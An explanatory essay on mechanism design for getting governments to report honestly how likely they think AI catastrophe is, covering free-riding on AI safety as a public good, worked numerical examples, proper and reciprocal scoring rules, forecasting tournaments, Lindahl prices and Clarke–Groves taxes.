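# Getting States to Report Honestly How Dangerous They Think AI Is: Scoring Rules, Public-Goods Taxes, Bets and Outcome-Linked Contracts

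## Why a state might misreport the risk it sees, and what an honest rule would need

Getting governments to report risks honestly is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for groups whose members hold private information and act in their own interests. It arises in proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Some governments think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and others doubt it, yet an agreement to make AI safer has to divide a burden among them, in the form of money, slower development, or restrictions on their own laboratories. It seems fair to ask the most of the states that see the most danger, since by their own estimates they gain the most from protection. But other states cannot check what a government privately believes, so if a higher estimate brings a larger share of the burden, a government can reduce its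 share by reporting a lower one.

Economists and forecasters have developed several methods that might encourage honest reports. A state could earn money for accurate forecasts, pay a tax that depends on how its report affects other states, stake money in a public bet, or sign a contract whose terms change with later events. Another approach is to set burdens regardless of what any state claims to believe. The incentive to misreport arises because AI safety is a public good.

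### AI safety as a public good

A public good is one that each party can enjoy without leaving less for the others, and that no party can keep from the others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) lists a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as examples among states. Some scientists already class AI safety as a public good, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) urges states to cooperate on emergency preparedness and on ways to verify safety claims. A programme that makes an AI system less likely to escape human control protects the states that paid for it and the states that did not. Each state is therefore tempted to let others pay ("free-ride"), and the group spends too little.

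Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include the same feature in a model of two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. They treat loss of control as a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and its rival. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a state that counts its own loss in full will deploy too early, because the total loss in a two-player race is twice what either player counts.

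The two models differ on how much a state's fear matters. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state pauses once the catastrophe it perceives is bad enough compared with the prize for winning. In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe stops affecting the decision once the race is under way, because a state that waits still suffers if its rival's system fails. If Tan is right, a government's fear is a poor guide to what it will do alone. It is still a guide to how much that government would value a joint agreement, because an agreement lowers the risk for all its members together. A burden-sharing rule must be based on that value.

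Some safety measures are only loosely public goods. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also advances AI capabilities, which gives states reasons to keep it to themselves. They also suggest there may be a "privileged group", the economist Mancur Olson's term for actors with enough at stake to provide a public good whatever the others do. For example, a great power that was very frightened of AI might pay for safety measures even if no other state did.

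### Three states and one programme

An invented example shows the incentive to misreport. States A, B and C would each lose $1,000 billion in an AI catastrophe. A joint safety programme would cost $60 billion and halve the probability of that catastrophe. A privately puts the probability at 10%, B at 4% and C at 1%.

Without the programme A expects to lose 10% of 1,000, which is 100. With it A expects to lose 50, so the programme is worth 50 to A. The same sum gives 20 for B and 5 for C. In general the benefit is ½ × p × 1,000, where p is the probability, so each percentage point of risk adds 5. (This treats a 10% chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than a sure loss of 100. A government that fears ruin more than that would value the programme more highly, and would have more to hide.)

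Under the agreement, each state reports a probability, which determines its reported benefit. If the reported benefits total at least 60, the programme goes ahead and the states split the cost in proportion to them. This follows the idea of Lindahl prices, under which each payer's share of a public good's cost matches the benefit it gets. If all three states report honestly, their benefits total 75, so each pays 80% of its own benefit (40 for A, 16 for B and 4 for C) and gains overall.

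If A reports 7% and the others stay honest, A's reported benefit falls to 35 and the total to exactly 60. The programme still goes ahead, but A pays 35 instead of 40. If only B misreports, giving 1%, its reported benefit is 5, the total is again 60, and B pays 5 instead of 16. If A and B both underreport in these ways, the total is 45 and the programme does not go ahead, although it costs 60 and the three states together value it at 75.

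| Reports by A, B, C | Total reported benefit | Payments by A, B, C | Net gains of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 4%, 1% | 75 | 40, 16, 4 | 10, 4, 1 |
| 7%, 4%, 1% | 60 | 35, 20, 5 | 15, 0, 0 |
| 10%, 1%, 1% | 60 | 50, 5, 5 | 0, 15, 0 |
| 7%, 1%, 1% | 45 | no programme | 0, 0, 0 |

Honest reports total 15 more than the programme costs, which equals three percentage points of reported risk. Either A or B could understate its risk by three points and the programme would still be funded, but not if both did so. If the other states' reported benefits add up to R, a state that reports a benefit of r pays 60 × r / (r + R). That payment rises with r, so the state does best with the lowest report that still gets the programme funded, which is r = 60 − R. When R is already 60 or more, the best report is zero. A and B's honest reports total 70, so C can report no risk, save 4 and still benefit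 from the programme.

The table also shows why the failure is hard to escape. Suppose A chooses only between 10% and 7%, and B only between 4% and 1%. Whatever B reports, A does at least as well with 7%, and whatever A reports, B does at least as well with 1%. Once both have understated, neither can gain by correcting its report alone. A could revive the programme by going back to 10%, but it would then pay 50 for a benefit of 50. Real governments would not know each other's reports so exactly, and a careful one would understate by less. It would still gain from doing so. If A reported 9% and its partners were honest, it would save about 1.4 at no risk to the programme.

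Economists described this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1954 Paul Samuelson wrote that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" about how much he wants a collective good. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey accompanying that year's economics prize, quotes Samuelson's remark and gives countries sharing the cost of slowing global warming as an example of the problem.

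### When a state would exaggerate

A state gains by understating its risk here because a higher report raises its own bill. Under a different rule, the same state may gain by exaggerating. Suppose a larger programme costs 90, has the same effect, and requires each state to pay a fixed 30 if reported benefits reach 90. Honest reports total 75, so the programme is rightly rejected. But A would get a benefit of 50 for a payment of 30, and it can get the programme approved by reporting a risk of 13%, which raises its reported benefit to 65 and the total to 65 + 20 + 5 = 90. A then gains 20, while B loses 10 and C loses 25.

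Restrictions on development can produce the same effect, because a cap on the most advanced systems binds the leading state first. A trailing state gives up little under such a cap and may gain a chance to catch up, so it has a motive to report a higher risk than it believes. The leader has the opposite motive. Readers of national risk statements therefore need to know who would bear the burden before guessing whether a state is overstating or understating the risk. Governments also hide what they think for ordinary bargaining reasons, whatever the cost-sharing rule.

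### False reports and sincere low estimates

In the third row of the table, B and C both report 1%, but B is lying, since it believes 4%, while C believes 1%. Nobody outside the two governments can tell which report is honest. Expert opinion can't settle it, because experts disagree about as widely as A, B and C do. Roussel and colleagues cite data on more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale, while median forecasts of human extinction are often near 5%. A government can therefore honestly arrive at a low figure. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) assumes that perceptions of AI risk vary around the world, and so expects the more worried governments and laboratories to lead any joint safety project.

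The two cases call for different treatment. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists the belief that developers can safely ignore safety risks among the misconceptions that hinder cooperation, and recommends correcting it. Better evidence could change C's estimate, but it would do little to change B's report, since B already believes 4% and understates it to save money. A change in the payment rule could make B report 4% but would leave C at 1%. If the true probability is 10%, the programme is worth 50 to each state and 150 in all, but even honest reports would put the total at 75, because an honest rule reveals what governments believe, whether or not they are right. The two cases can also overlap, since a government that saves money by giving a low estimate has little reason to pay for research that might raise it.

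### Three conditions on a rule

Leonid Hurwicz, who founded mechanism design, described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. Economists often judge such rules by three conditions, and the proportional split in the example does not meet all of them.

A rule is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best choice. In the strong version, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences attributes to Hurwicz, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other participants report. The weak version requires only that honesty is best when the others are honest too. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone. The proportional split fails even the weak version, because A gains 5 by lying when its partners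 are honest. But the lie is not a dominant strategy for A. If B reported 3%, A's report of 7% would bring the total to only 55 and the programme would not go ahead, whereas an honest 10% would save it and leave A about 7 better off.

The participation constraint requires that each party expects to do at least as well inside the scheme as outside it. Whether it is met depends on what happens when a state refuses to join. If any refusal ends the programme, all three states gain by joining, as the first row of the table shows. If A and B would carry on without C, then C does better outside, with a benefit of 5 and no bill, than inside, with a net gain of 1. A and B don't have this option, because if either stayed out, the other two states could not reach 60.

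Budget balance means that all payments sum to zero, counting the programme's cost as money paid out, so no outside money is needed and none is wasted. The proportional split always collects exactly 60, so it meets this condition. The condition matters among states because they have no common treasury to cover a shortfall or absorb a surplus.

Each condition is easy to meet alone, but it is harder to meet several at once and also get an efficient result. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy, where people trade goods they already own, no rule can make honesty a dominant strategy, leave nobody worse off for taking part, and always reach an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

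### The revelation principle

States could settle burdens by haggling at a summit, publishing rival risk assessments, voting, or trading concessions on other matters, instead of submitting probabilities to a formula. There are too many such procedures to check how each one affects honesty, but the revelation principle makes this unnecessary. Under a direct rule, each participant reports its private information, and a formula turns the reports into a decision and payments. According to the principle, any outcome that rational participants would reach in equilibrium under any procedure is also the outcome of some direct rule under which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

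The proof uses a trustworthy mediator who lies on the participants' behalf. In the equilibrium of the original procedure, each state shades its claims as suits it. The mediator asks each state in confidence for its true belief, works out the message that a state with that belief would have sent, and carries out what the original procedure would have produced. A state that lied to the mediator would only be replacing the message it had already found best. As Myerson (2007) writes in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, in equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself".

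Suppose, for example, that under the proportional split the three states report 8%, 3.2% and 0.8%, each a fifth below its real belief. Their reported benefits are 40, 16 and 4, which total 60. No state gains by changing its report alone, because a lower report would end the programme and a higher one would raise that state's payment. A mediator could get the same result by asking for true beliefs and reducing each report by a fifth. Honest reports of 10%, 4% and 1% would then lead to the same payments, and no state would gain by misreporting. But this discount suits only these beliefs. If B really believed 3%, the discounted total would be 56, below the 60 needed, and the programme would fail even though the states would value it at 70. The difficulty is finding a rule that works for all the beliefs states might hold.

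The principle is most useful to a designer for ruling out results. If no direct rule with honest reports can produce a result, no summit or treaty procedure can either, as long as participants act rationally.

In an example from Myerson, a mediator can get a buyer and a seller to report honestly only by blocking some trades that would benefit both. The seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and the buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values equally likely. If the mediator sets the price halfway between the reported values, a seller who values the object at $0 expects a profit of $30 from honesty and $45 from claiming $80. The best plan that removes this incentive to lie sometimes blocks the sale. If the seller reports $0 and the buyer $20, the sale goes through five times in six, at $20. If they report $80 and $100, it also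 goes through five times in six, at $80. The seller who values the object at $0 then expects $33.33 from either honesty or lying, and a sale that would benefit both sides fails to happen in one case in twelve.

That plan also depends on secrecy. If the seller learned before reporting that the buyer had reported $100, he would earn $50 by being honest and about $67 by lying. States often announce their views on AI risk publicly and one after another, so a rule that relies on sealed reports may not keep them honest. A rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy is more robust, because a state that has heard the others' reports still does best by reporting honestly.

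The principle is also limited, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out, because it guarantees only that honest reporting is one equilibrium, and there may be others with worse results. Under the mediator's discounted rule, for instance, it is also an equilibrium for all three states to report zero. Only A could conceivably rescue the programme by changing its report alone, and it would have to claim a risk of 15% and pay the whole 60 for a benefit of 50.

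## The case for paying by accuracy: proper scoring rules

Under the proportional split, a state's report changes its share of the bill, but the state gets no reward for accuracy. Forecasters would add a separate payment that depends on the report and on what later happens. With a suitable formula, a state expects to earn the most from this payment by reporting the probability it believes.

People who run forecasting tournaments treat proper scoring as a basic requirement. Some researchers would relax it for threats to humanity's survival, because they think underestimating such a threat is much worse than overestimating it and should be penalised more. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that lopsided scoring would distort the forecasts and damage forecasters' credibility. They think policymakers should instead get an unbiased estimate first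 and then decide how cautious to be. An AI agreement that followed this advice would collect honest probabilities and put any extra caution into the size of the programme.

### Why honesty pays under the quadratic rule

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster expects to earn at least as much by reporting her true belief as by reporting anything else. The rule is strictly proper if she expects to earn less from every other report.

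The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Let r be the reported probability of a catastrophe by some agreed date, and let x be 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. K is a sum of money that sets the scale:

payment = K × [1 − (r − x)²]

A state that believes the probability is p expects the payment for x = 1 with probability p and the payment for x = 0 with probability 1 − p. Its expected payment is therefore

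K × [1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²] = K × [1 − p(1 − p)] − K × (r − p)²

The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and a loss otherwise. So a state that believes p but reports r loses K × (r − p)² on average compared with reporting p, and it does best by reporting honestly.

Suppose K is $100 billion. State A, which believes 10%, loses $90 million on average by reporting 7% and $10 million by reporting 9%. Because the loss grows with the square of the lie, the rule is weak against small ones. (Reporting 7% also saved A $5 billion on its share of the programme, and whether any affordable K could outweigh a saving like that is a separate question.)

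### The general form

The quadratic rule belongs to a large family. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the description of that family from McCarthy in 1956 to Gneiting and Raftery's general theorem. The statistician Leonard Savage also gave a version in 1971. For a yes-or-no event, every strictly proper rule with finite payments has the form

S(r, x) = G(r) + G′(r) × (x − r)

where G is a strictly convex function (a curve that bends upwards everywhere) and G′ is its slope. For the quadratic rule with K = 1, G(r) = 1 − r + r².

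A forecaster who believes p and reports r expects a payment of G(r) + G′(r) × (p − r), which is the height at p of the tangent to the curve G at r. Because G is strictly convex, the tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at r, so the forecaster expects the full G(p) only if she reports r = p. The gap between the curve and the tangent at p is the expected payment she loses by misreporting. A designer can therefore choose where misreporting loses the most money by making the curve bend more sharply there.

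### Small probabilities

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are often small, and the quadratic rule gives states little reason to report small probabilities carefully. With K at $100 billion, a state that believes 1% and reports zero loses $10 million on average. A state that believes 0.1% and reports zero loses $100,000 on average.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found the same weakness in ordinary forecasting contests that score people relative to the crowd. If the crowd says 5% and one forecaster knows for certain that the event won't happen, reporting 0% improves her score relative to the crowd by 0.00125. Good forecasters beat the crowd by about 0.05 on average, so she has little reason to spend time on the question.

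The logarithmic rule does better here. It pays K × ln r if the event happens and K × ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. Frongillo and Waggoner, in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, give a short proof that it is proper. The expected loss from reporting r is

K × [p × ln(p / r) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − r))]

which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. Under the quadratic rule, a state that believes 1% and reports 0.1% loses less than a hundredth of what it would lose by reporting 40% when it believed 50%. Under the logarithmic rule it loses about 70% as much.

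Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend logarithmic scoring for threats to survival for this reason, and also because of how it treats false certainty. A forecaster who calls an event impossible gets a score of minus infinity if it happens, and she can never make up the loss as she could under the quadratic rule. Since no state could pay an infinite fine, a scheme for states would have to cap the loss or forbid reports of exactly zero.

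### Prizes for the best forecaster

Few tournaments pay forecasters according to their scores. Most rank them and give prizes to the top few, so honest reporting may no longer be a forecaster's best strategy. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event is 80% likely and one who believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which in her view is 20% likely. If she instead reports a probability above 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, which in her view is 80% likely.

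Real competitors do this. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results told the organisers that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then looked for the entry most likely to win a prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without using chance can make honesty strictly best. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of the prize.

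The lottery adapts an earlier method by Kilgour and Gerchak, which would suit states better because it pays in money and needs no outside funding. Each participant receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always sum to zero. A state's report doesn't affect the others' scores, so honesty is still its best choice. With the quadratic rule and K at $100 billion, A expects to gain $585 million, B $225 million and C $450 million, each by its own estimate. All three expect to gain because each thinks the others are wrong, and this holds as long as none of them treats the others' reports as evidence. Taken alone, the scoring scheme therefore appears to meet all three conditions: incentive compatibility, participation and budget balance.

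However, Sempere and Lawsen argue that relative scoring discourages people from sharing what they know. One of the ten best-ranked forecasters on the website Metaculus reported to them commenting less in tournaments with cash prizes. A government that learned of an alarming laboratory result would likewise earn more by keeping it from its partners, who need that information more than they need its forecast.

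### What the payment is worth after a catastrophe

All these proofs assume that a dollar is worth the same whether or not the catastrophe happens. If AI destroys a government, or the economy in which it could spend the money, payment for a correct warning is worth nothing to it, so only the payment it would get if it survived matters.

Under the quadratic rule, that payment is K × (1 − r²), which is highest when r is zero. With K at $100 billion, A collects $99 billion in a surviving world if it honestly reports a 10% risk and $100 billion if it reports no risk, so it gains $1 billion by lying.

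Choosing a different proper rule does not help. Under any such rule, the payment when nothing happens is G(r) − r × G′(r), where r is the reported risk and G is the curve the designer picks. The slope of this payment is −r × G″(r), where G″ measures how sharply the curve bends. Since G always bends upwards, the payment falls as the reported risk rises. The logarithmic rule's infinite penalty does not fix this, because it is due only if the catastrophe happens, when nobody could collect it.

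In the zero-sum version, if A reports honestly and no catastrophe comes, it pays $345 million to B and $570 million to C, a total of $915 million. A, the most worried state, therefore pays the others in every outcome where anyone can still use the money.

The distortion is a matter of degree when money keeps some value. Suppose a dollar after the catastrophe is worth a fraction v of a dollar without it. Under any strictly proper rule the best report then satisfies

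r / (1 − r) = v × p / (1 − p)

With v at one half, A's best report is about 5.3% instead of 10%. With v at one tenth it is about 1.1%, almost the same as C's. A disaster that left governments standing but poor could push v above 1, and then states would exaggerate the risk. An organiser who knew v could correct the reports unless v were zero, in which case every state would report zero. But each government's v is as private as its p. Prepaid bets are meant to avoid the problem by having the sceptic hand over money at the start.

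On Metaculus, where users earn points for accurate forecasts, one user remarked half in jest that the best strategy for the question of human extinction by 2100 was to give the lowest possible probability. If humanity survives, the user collects the points, and if it doesn't, nobody will care. A commenter on *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, quoted the remark and warned others not to defer to such forecasts, because some users seemed to take the idea seriously.

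Another commenter replied that the incentive is tiny. The user will almost certainly be dead by 2100, or the site will be gone, or the points will mean nothing. One rough calculation put the chance that the points would ever matter at about one in ten thousand, so even a slight concern for accuracy would outweigh the incentive. The commenter conceded that the argument has more force over shorter periods. Governments would face those shorter periods, because a treaty would probably settle payments every few years, in real money, with the same finance ministries that benefit from a low report. The Metaculus question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), stood at 1% in late 2025 with about 1,800 forecasters, and nobody can tell from the 1% forecast how many of them were being strategic.

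### Reciprocal scoring

One reply is to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and pay each forecaster for predicting the other team's median forecast, so the organisers can calculate scores as soon as the forecasts are in. If each forecaster expects the other team to look hard for the truth, her best prediction of its median is her own best estimate of the truth.

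Their first experiment tested whether this reduces accuracy. In June 2021 they recruited 1,479 people online, kept 1,284 after excluding those who answered carelessly, and asked them ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather that would all resolve on 30 June. One group competed for $100 prizes on ordinary quadratic scores. A second group competed for the same prizes by coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments). A control group entered a draw that did not depend on accuracy.

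On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 with quadratic scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. The difference between the two scored groups could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than quadratic scoring (−0.51 against −0.61). Both scored groups competed for five top prizes, which weakens the comparison because such prizes encourage extreme answers. The experiment also provides little evidence about lying, since nobody in it had anything to gain from giving a particular answer.

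The second study applied the method to a question whose answer could not be checked. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would prevent. The teams had no contact with each other, yet they ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But their combined median forecasts of total deaths were too low, at 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 in 2020 and just under 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

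In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who replied said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. The forecasters were volunteers chosen for their skill and had no stake in the policies.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues admit that the method is "not knave-proof". In their example, three forecasters win a prize if they all give the same number of future pandemic deaths. Careful research would lead each to 500 million, but they also win if all three say zero, and none of them gains by changing her answer alone. Agreeing on zero no longer works if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the research honestly. To guard against outright collusion, they suggest hiding who is on which team, watching how forecasters reason and using more than two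 teams. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock set a stricter condition. They say the method works only if each team assumes the other is playing "a purely epistemic game", meaning that it cares only about the truth.

States could hardly assume that of one another, and they can't be anonymous. Suppose reciprocal scoring pays each state K × [1 − d²], where d is the distance between its report and the average of the other two. With K at $100 billion, honest reports of 10%, 4% and 1% cost A about $563 million, B $23 million and C $360 million, compared with full agreement. If all three say 1%, nobody loses anything, and A or B would lose money by returning to its true estimate, so the scoring would enforce the collusion. Agreeing on 10% would earn the states the same payment, so the cost of the programme would determine which number they chose, and A and B both have reason to prefer a low one.

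### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring is one of several methods that economists and computer scientists have developed for questions whose answers nobody can check. A 2005 paper by Miller and colleagues introduced the name peer prediction for a method that uses one participant's report to forecast another's and pays according to the quality of the forecast.

Suppose A and B each test the same AI system, and each gets either an alarming or a reassuring result. The tests usually agree, so a state that has seen one result thinks it 70% likely that the other state has seen the same. The organiser knows this. If A reports an alarming result, the organiser records a 70% forecast that B will report one too, and if A reports a reassuring result, the organiser records a 30% forecast that B will report an alarming one. Once B has reported, the organiser pays A by the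 quadratic rule.

If B is honest, A expects 79% of K from honesty and 63% from lying. But if both states say "reassuring" every time, each gets 91% of K on top of the money it saves by hiding the results. Always saying "alarming" pays just as well, but would presumably lead to a larger bill.

Later designs make empty agreement less profitable, usually by asking many questions and comparing whole sets of answers. Frongillo and Waggoner describe one by Kong that achieves the strongest possible form of truthfulness with a fixed number of questions. These designs need similar, independent questions, but whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century is a single question.

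Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, works with a single question. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. Respondents earn one bonus for accurate predictions and another for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30% of respondents say the risk is above 5% and the group had predicted 20%, those who gave that answer earn the second bonus. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who holds a view therefore expects it to be more common than the group predicts, and so expects to do best by stating it.

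This reasoning requires people to start from shared assumptions and to differ only in what they have since learned. Karger, Monrad and colleagues point out that a related method, choice-matching, needs a similar assumption. Governments that disagree about AI may well not share the same starting assumptions. Newer versions of the serum need only three respondents, so the small number of states would not rule the method out, but agreement among them might. If all three say the risk is low and predict that everyone will say so, the answer is exactly as common as predicted, and no one gains or loses a bonus. Any saving on the burden from reporting a low risk would then favour that answer.

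### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament that used reciprocal scoring for forecasts of the risk from AI. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part between June and October. The institute used reciprocal scoring for every forecast beyond 2030. Participants gave their own estimates and also predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. They worked in teams and could win prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

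| Median forecast for AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left): superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left): AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

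The two groups' estimates differed nearly sixfold for catastrophe by 2100 and eightfold for extinction, and months of argument did little to close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the money on offer for persuading others. Some participants blamed the format, recalling that they waited a week or more for replies and worked with a dozen anonymous usernames. Because the disagreement persisted even though participants were paid for accuracy and persuasion, it looks sincere, like the difference between A and C.

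The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the fifth of AI experts with the highest reciprocal scores, only five people, the median for catastrophe by 2100 was 3%, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. This might mean that the less worried forecasters were right. Hadshar suggests instead that superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting one another, as members of a small community that has spent years discussing forecasts together. A bloc of allied governments would have the same advantage over an outsider, whether or not the bloc was right about AI.

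The wording of the question can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that asking for odds (such as one in a million) instead of a percentage lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. One of its employees thought the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers. A treaty would still have to specify the wording of its question, because a government that wanted to report a low figure could otherwise choose wording that produced one.

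The forecasts were made before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The institute designed the tournament to check accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050, and to see whether people who do well on near questions also do well on distant ones. One commenter on the announcement noted that several forecasters with strong results in a 2023 contest gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster, but called this a very small sample.

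In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the institute also interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 nearer-term questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' views on whether AI will cause extinction by 2100. Governments will still be able to spend money when questions like these resolve, so an ordinary proper scoring rule could reward honest answers.

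Scoring forecasts of next year's AI incidents would still leave the report that sets the burden unchecked. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising degree on 45 shorter-run indicators. A and C might likewise give the same honest forecast of next year's incidents and still disagree tenfold about catastrophe. Scoring can't test what each state thinks those incidents imply about extinction, so A could forecast them honestly and go on reporting 1%.

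## The case for charging states by benefit or by effect on others: Lindahl prices and Clarke–Groves taxes

A scoring rule adds a payment separate from a state's bill, whereas economists who study public goods have proposed ways to set the bill itself. Lindahl prices charge each state in proportion to the benefit it reports. Clarke–Groves taxes fix each state's share of the cost before anyone reports, then charge a state extra only if its report changes the decision and leaves the others worse off. Lindahl prices look fairer but give states a reason to understate their benefit. Clarke–Groves taxes make honesty a dominant strategy but create new problems with money, collusion and shared evidence.

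### Lindahl prices and Samuelson's condition

Charging by benefit goes back to the economists Knut Wicksell and Erik Lindahl. According to the encyclopedia article *Public Expenditures*, Wicksell proposed in 1896 that voters consider each spending plan together with a plan for paying for it, so that a worthwhile plan could win unanimous support. Lindahl developed the idea by giving each taxpayer a personal price. Buyers in an ordinary market face one price and buy different amounts, whereas Lindahl's taxpayers all receive the same amount of the public good at different prices, set so that everyone wants that amount.

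The 40/16/4 split between states A, B and C fits this description if the states can choose how much to spend. Suppose that spending q (in billions of dollars) removes this share of the risk:

½ × (q / 60)^0.8

Spending 60 then halves the risk, as before, and each extra dollar does a little less than the last. At q = 60, one more dollar brings an expected benefit of 10/15 of a dollar to A, 4/15 to B and 1/15 to C. These add up to one dollar, so the group should stop there. Under Samuelson's condition, which Paul Samuelson set out in 1954, a group should buy a public good until the benefits of one more unit, added across all members, equal its cost.

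Under Lindahl prices, each state pays what the last dollar spent is worth to it. A pays 10/15 of every dollar, B pays 4/15 and C pays 1/15, so they contribute 40, 16 and 4 to a total of 60. At those prices each government, choosing alone, would want total spending of exactly 60. Every state keeps the same fraction of its benefit, so advocates of benefit taxation consider the split fair. Wicksell, however, thought tax shares could be just only if the distribution of income was already just. That is a large assumption between states, because a rich country can offer more than a poor one to avoid the same danger.

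Lindahl prices depend on the benefits people report, so Samuelson's objection about false signals applies to them. Groves and Ledyard's *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods* (1977) showed that if a government charges Lindahl prices based on these reports, people will in general report falsely and the government will buy too little of the public good.

In the example, if B and C report honestly, A does best by reporting 9%. Spending falls from 60 to about 42, and A's net gain rises from 10 to 10.6. If all three states adjust their reports until none can gain by changing its own, A reports 9.6%, B 2.1% and C zero, and they spend only 17. Their combined gain falls from 15 to about 10. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, described the same process of trial and error, which settles at a stable amount that is too small.

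### The Groves payment

Clarke's remedy was to have an organiser first set each state's share of the cost without using that state's report. Suppose the three states split the original 60 billion programme equally, at 20 billion each. A state's net value is its benefit minus its share, so A's is 30 billion, B's is 0 and C's is −15 billion. Each state reports its net value, and the programme goes ahead if the reports total at least zero. Honest reports total 15 billion here, so it goes ahead.

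Equal shares alone would not keep the states honest. A would exaggerate without limit to make sure the programme went ahead, and C would claim whatever loss might stop it. Theodore Groves found a payment that removes both incentives to misreport. If the programme goes ahead, each state receives the total of the other states' reported net values, or pays that amount if the total is negative. It also receives an amount h, which may depend on the others' reports but not on its own.

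Let v be a state's true net value, r the net value it reports, and S the total of the others' reports. The state ends up with

v + S + h if r + S ≥ 0 (the programme goes ahead)

h if r + S < 0 (it does not)

The state therefore gains from the programme when v + S is above zero and loses from it when v + S is below zero. If it reports r = v, the programme goes ahead exactly when v + S ≥ 0, so it always gets the outcome it prefers. No other report can do better, and some do worse. This holds for every value of S, whether or not the other states are honest, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy.

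### Clarke's pivotal tax

If h is zero, the organiser would pay 15 to B and 30 to C and collect 15 from A, so it would need 30 from outside. Clarke's version avoids this by setting h to −S when S is positive and to zero otherwise. A state then pays only if its report changes the decision, in which case it is called pivotal and pays the net loss that the change causes the others.

Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, call the Clarke–Groves tax "bizarre". They trace the idea to William Vickrey's 1961 paper on markets for private goods, and say that Clarke and Groves independently developed the public-goods version.

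Without A, the net values of B and C total −15 and the programme would not go ahead. A is therefore pivotal and pays a tax of 15 on top of its share of 20. The total is 15 without B and 30 without C, so the programme would go ahead without either one and neither pays a tax. A ends up 15 better off, B breaks even and C is 15 worse off.

A cannot lower its tax by lying. If it reports 8% instead of 10%, the programme still goes ahead and A still pays 15. If it reports 6%, the programme fails and A loses its net gain. B has no reason to lie either. If B reported no risk at all, its net value would be −20, the total would fall to −5, and B would pay a tax of 15 to stop a programme that would have left it no worse off. C could stop the programme only by claiming a loss of more than 30, and it would then pay a tax of 30 to avoid a loss of 15.

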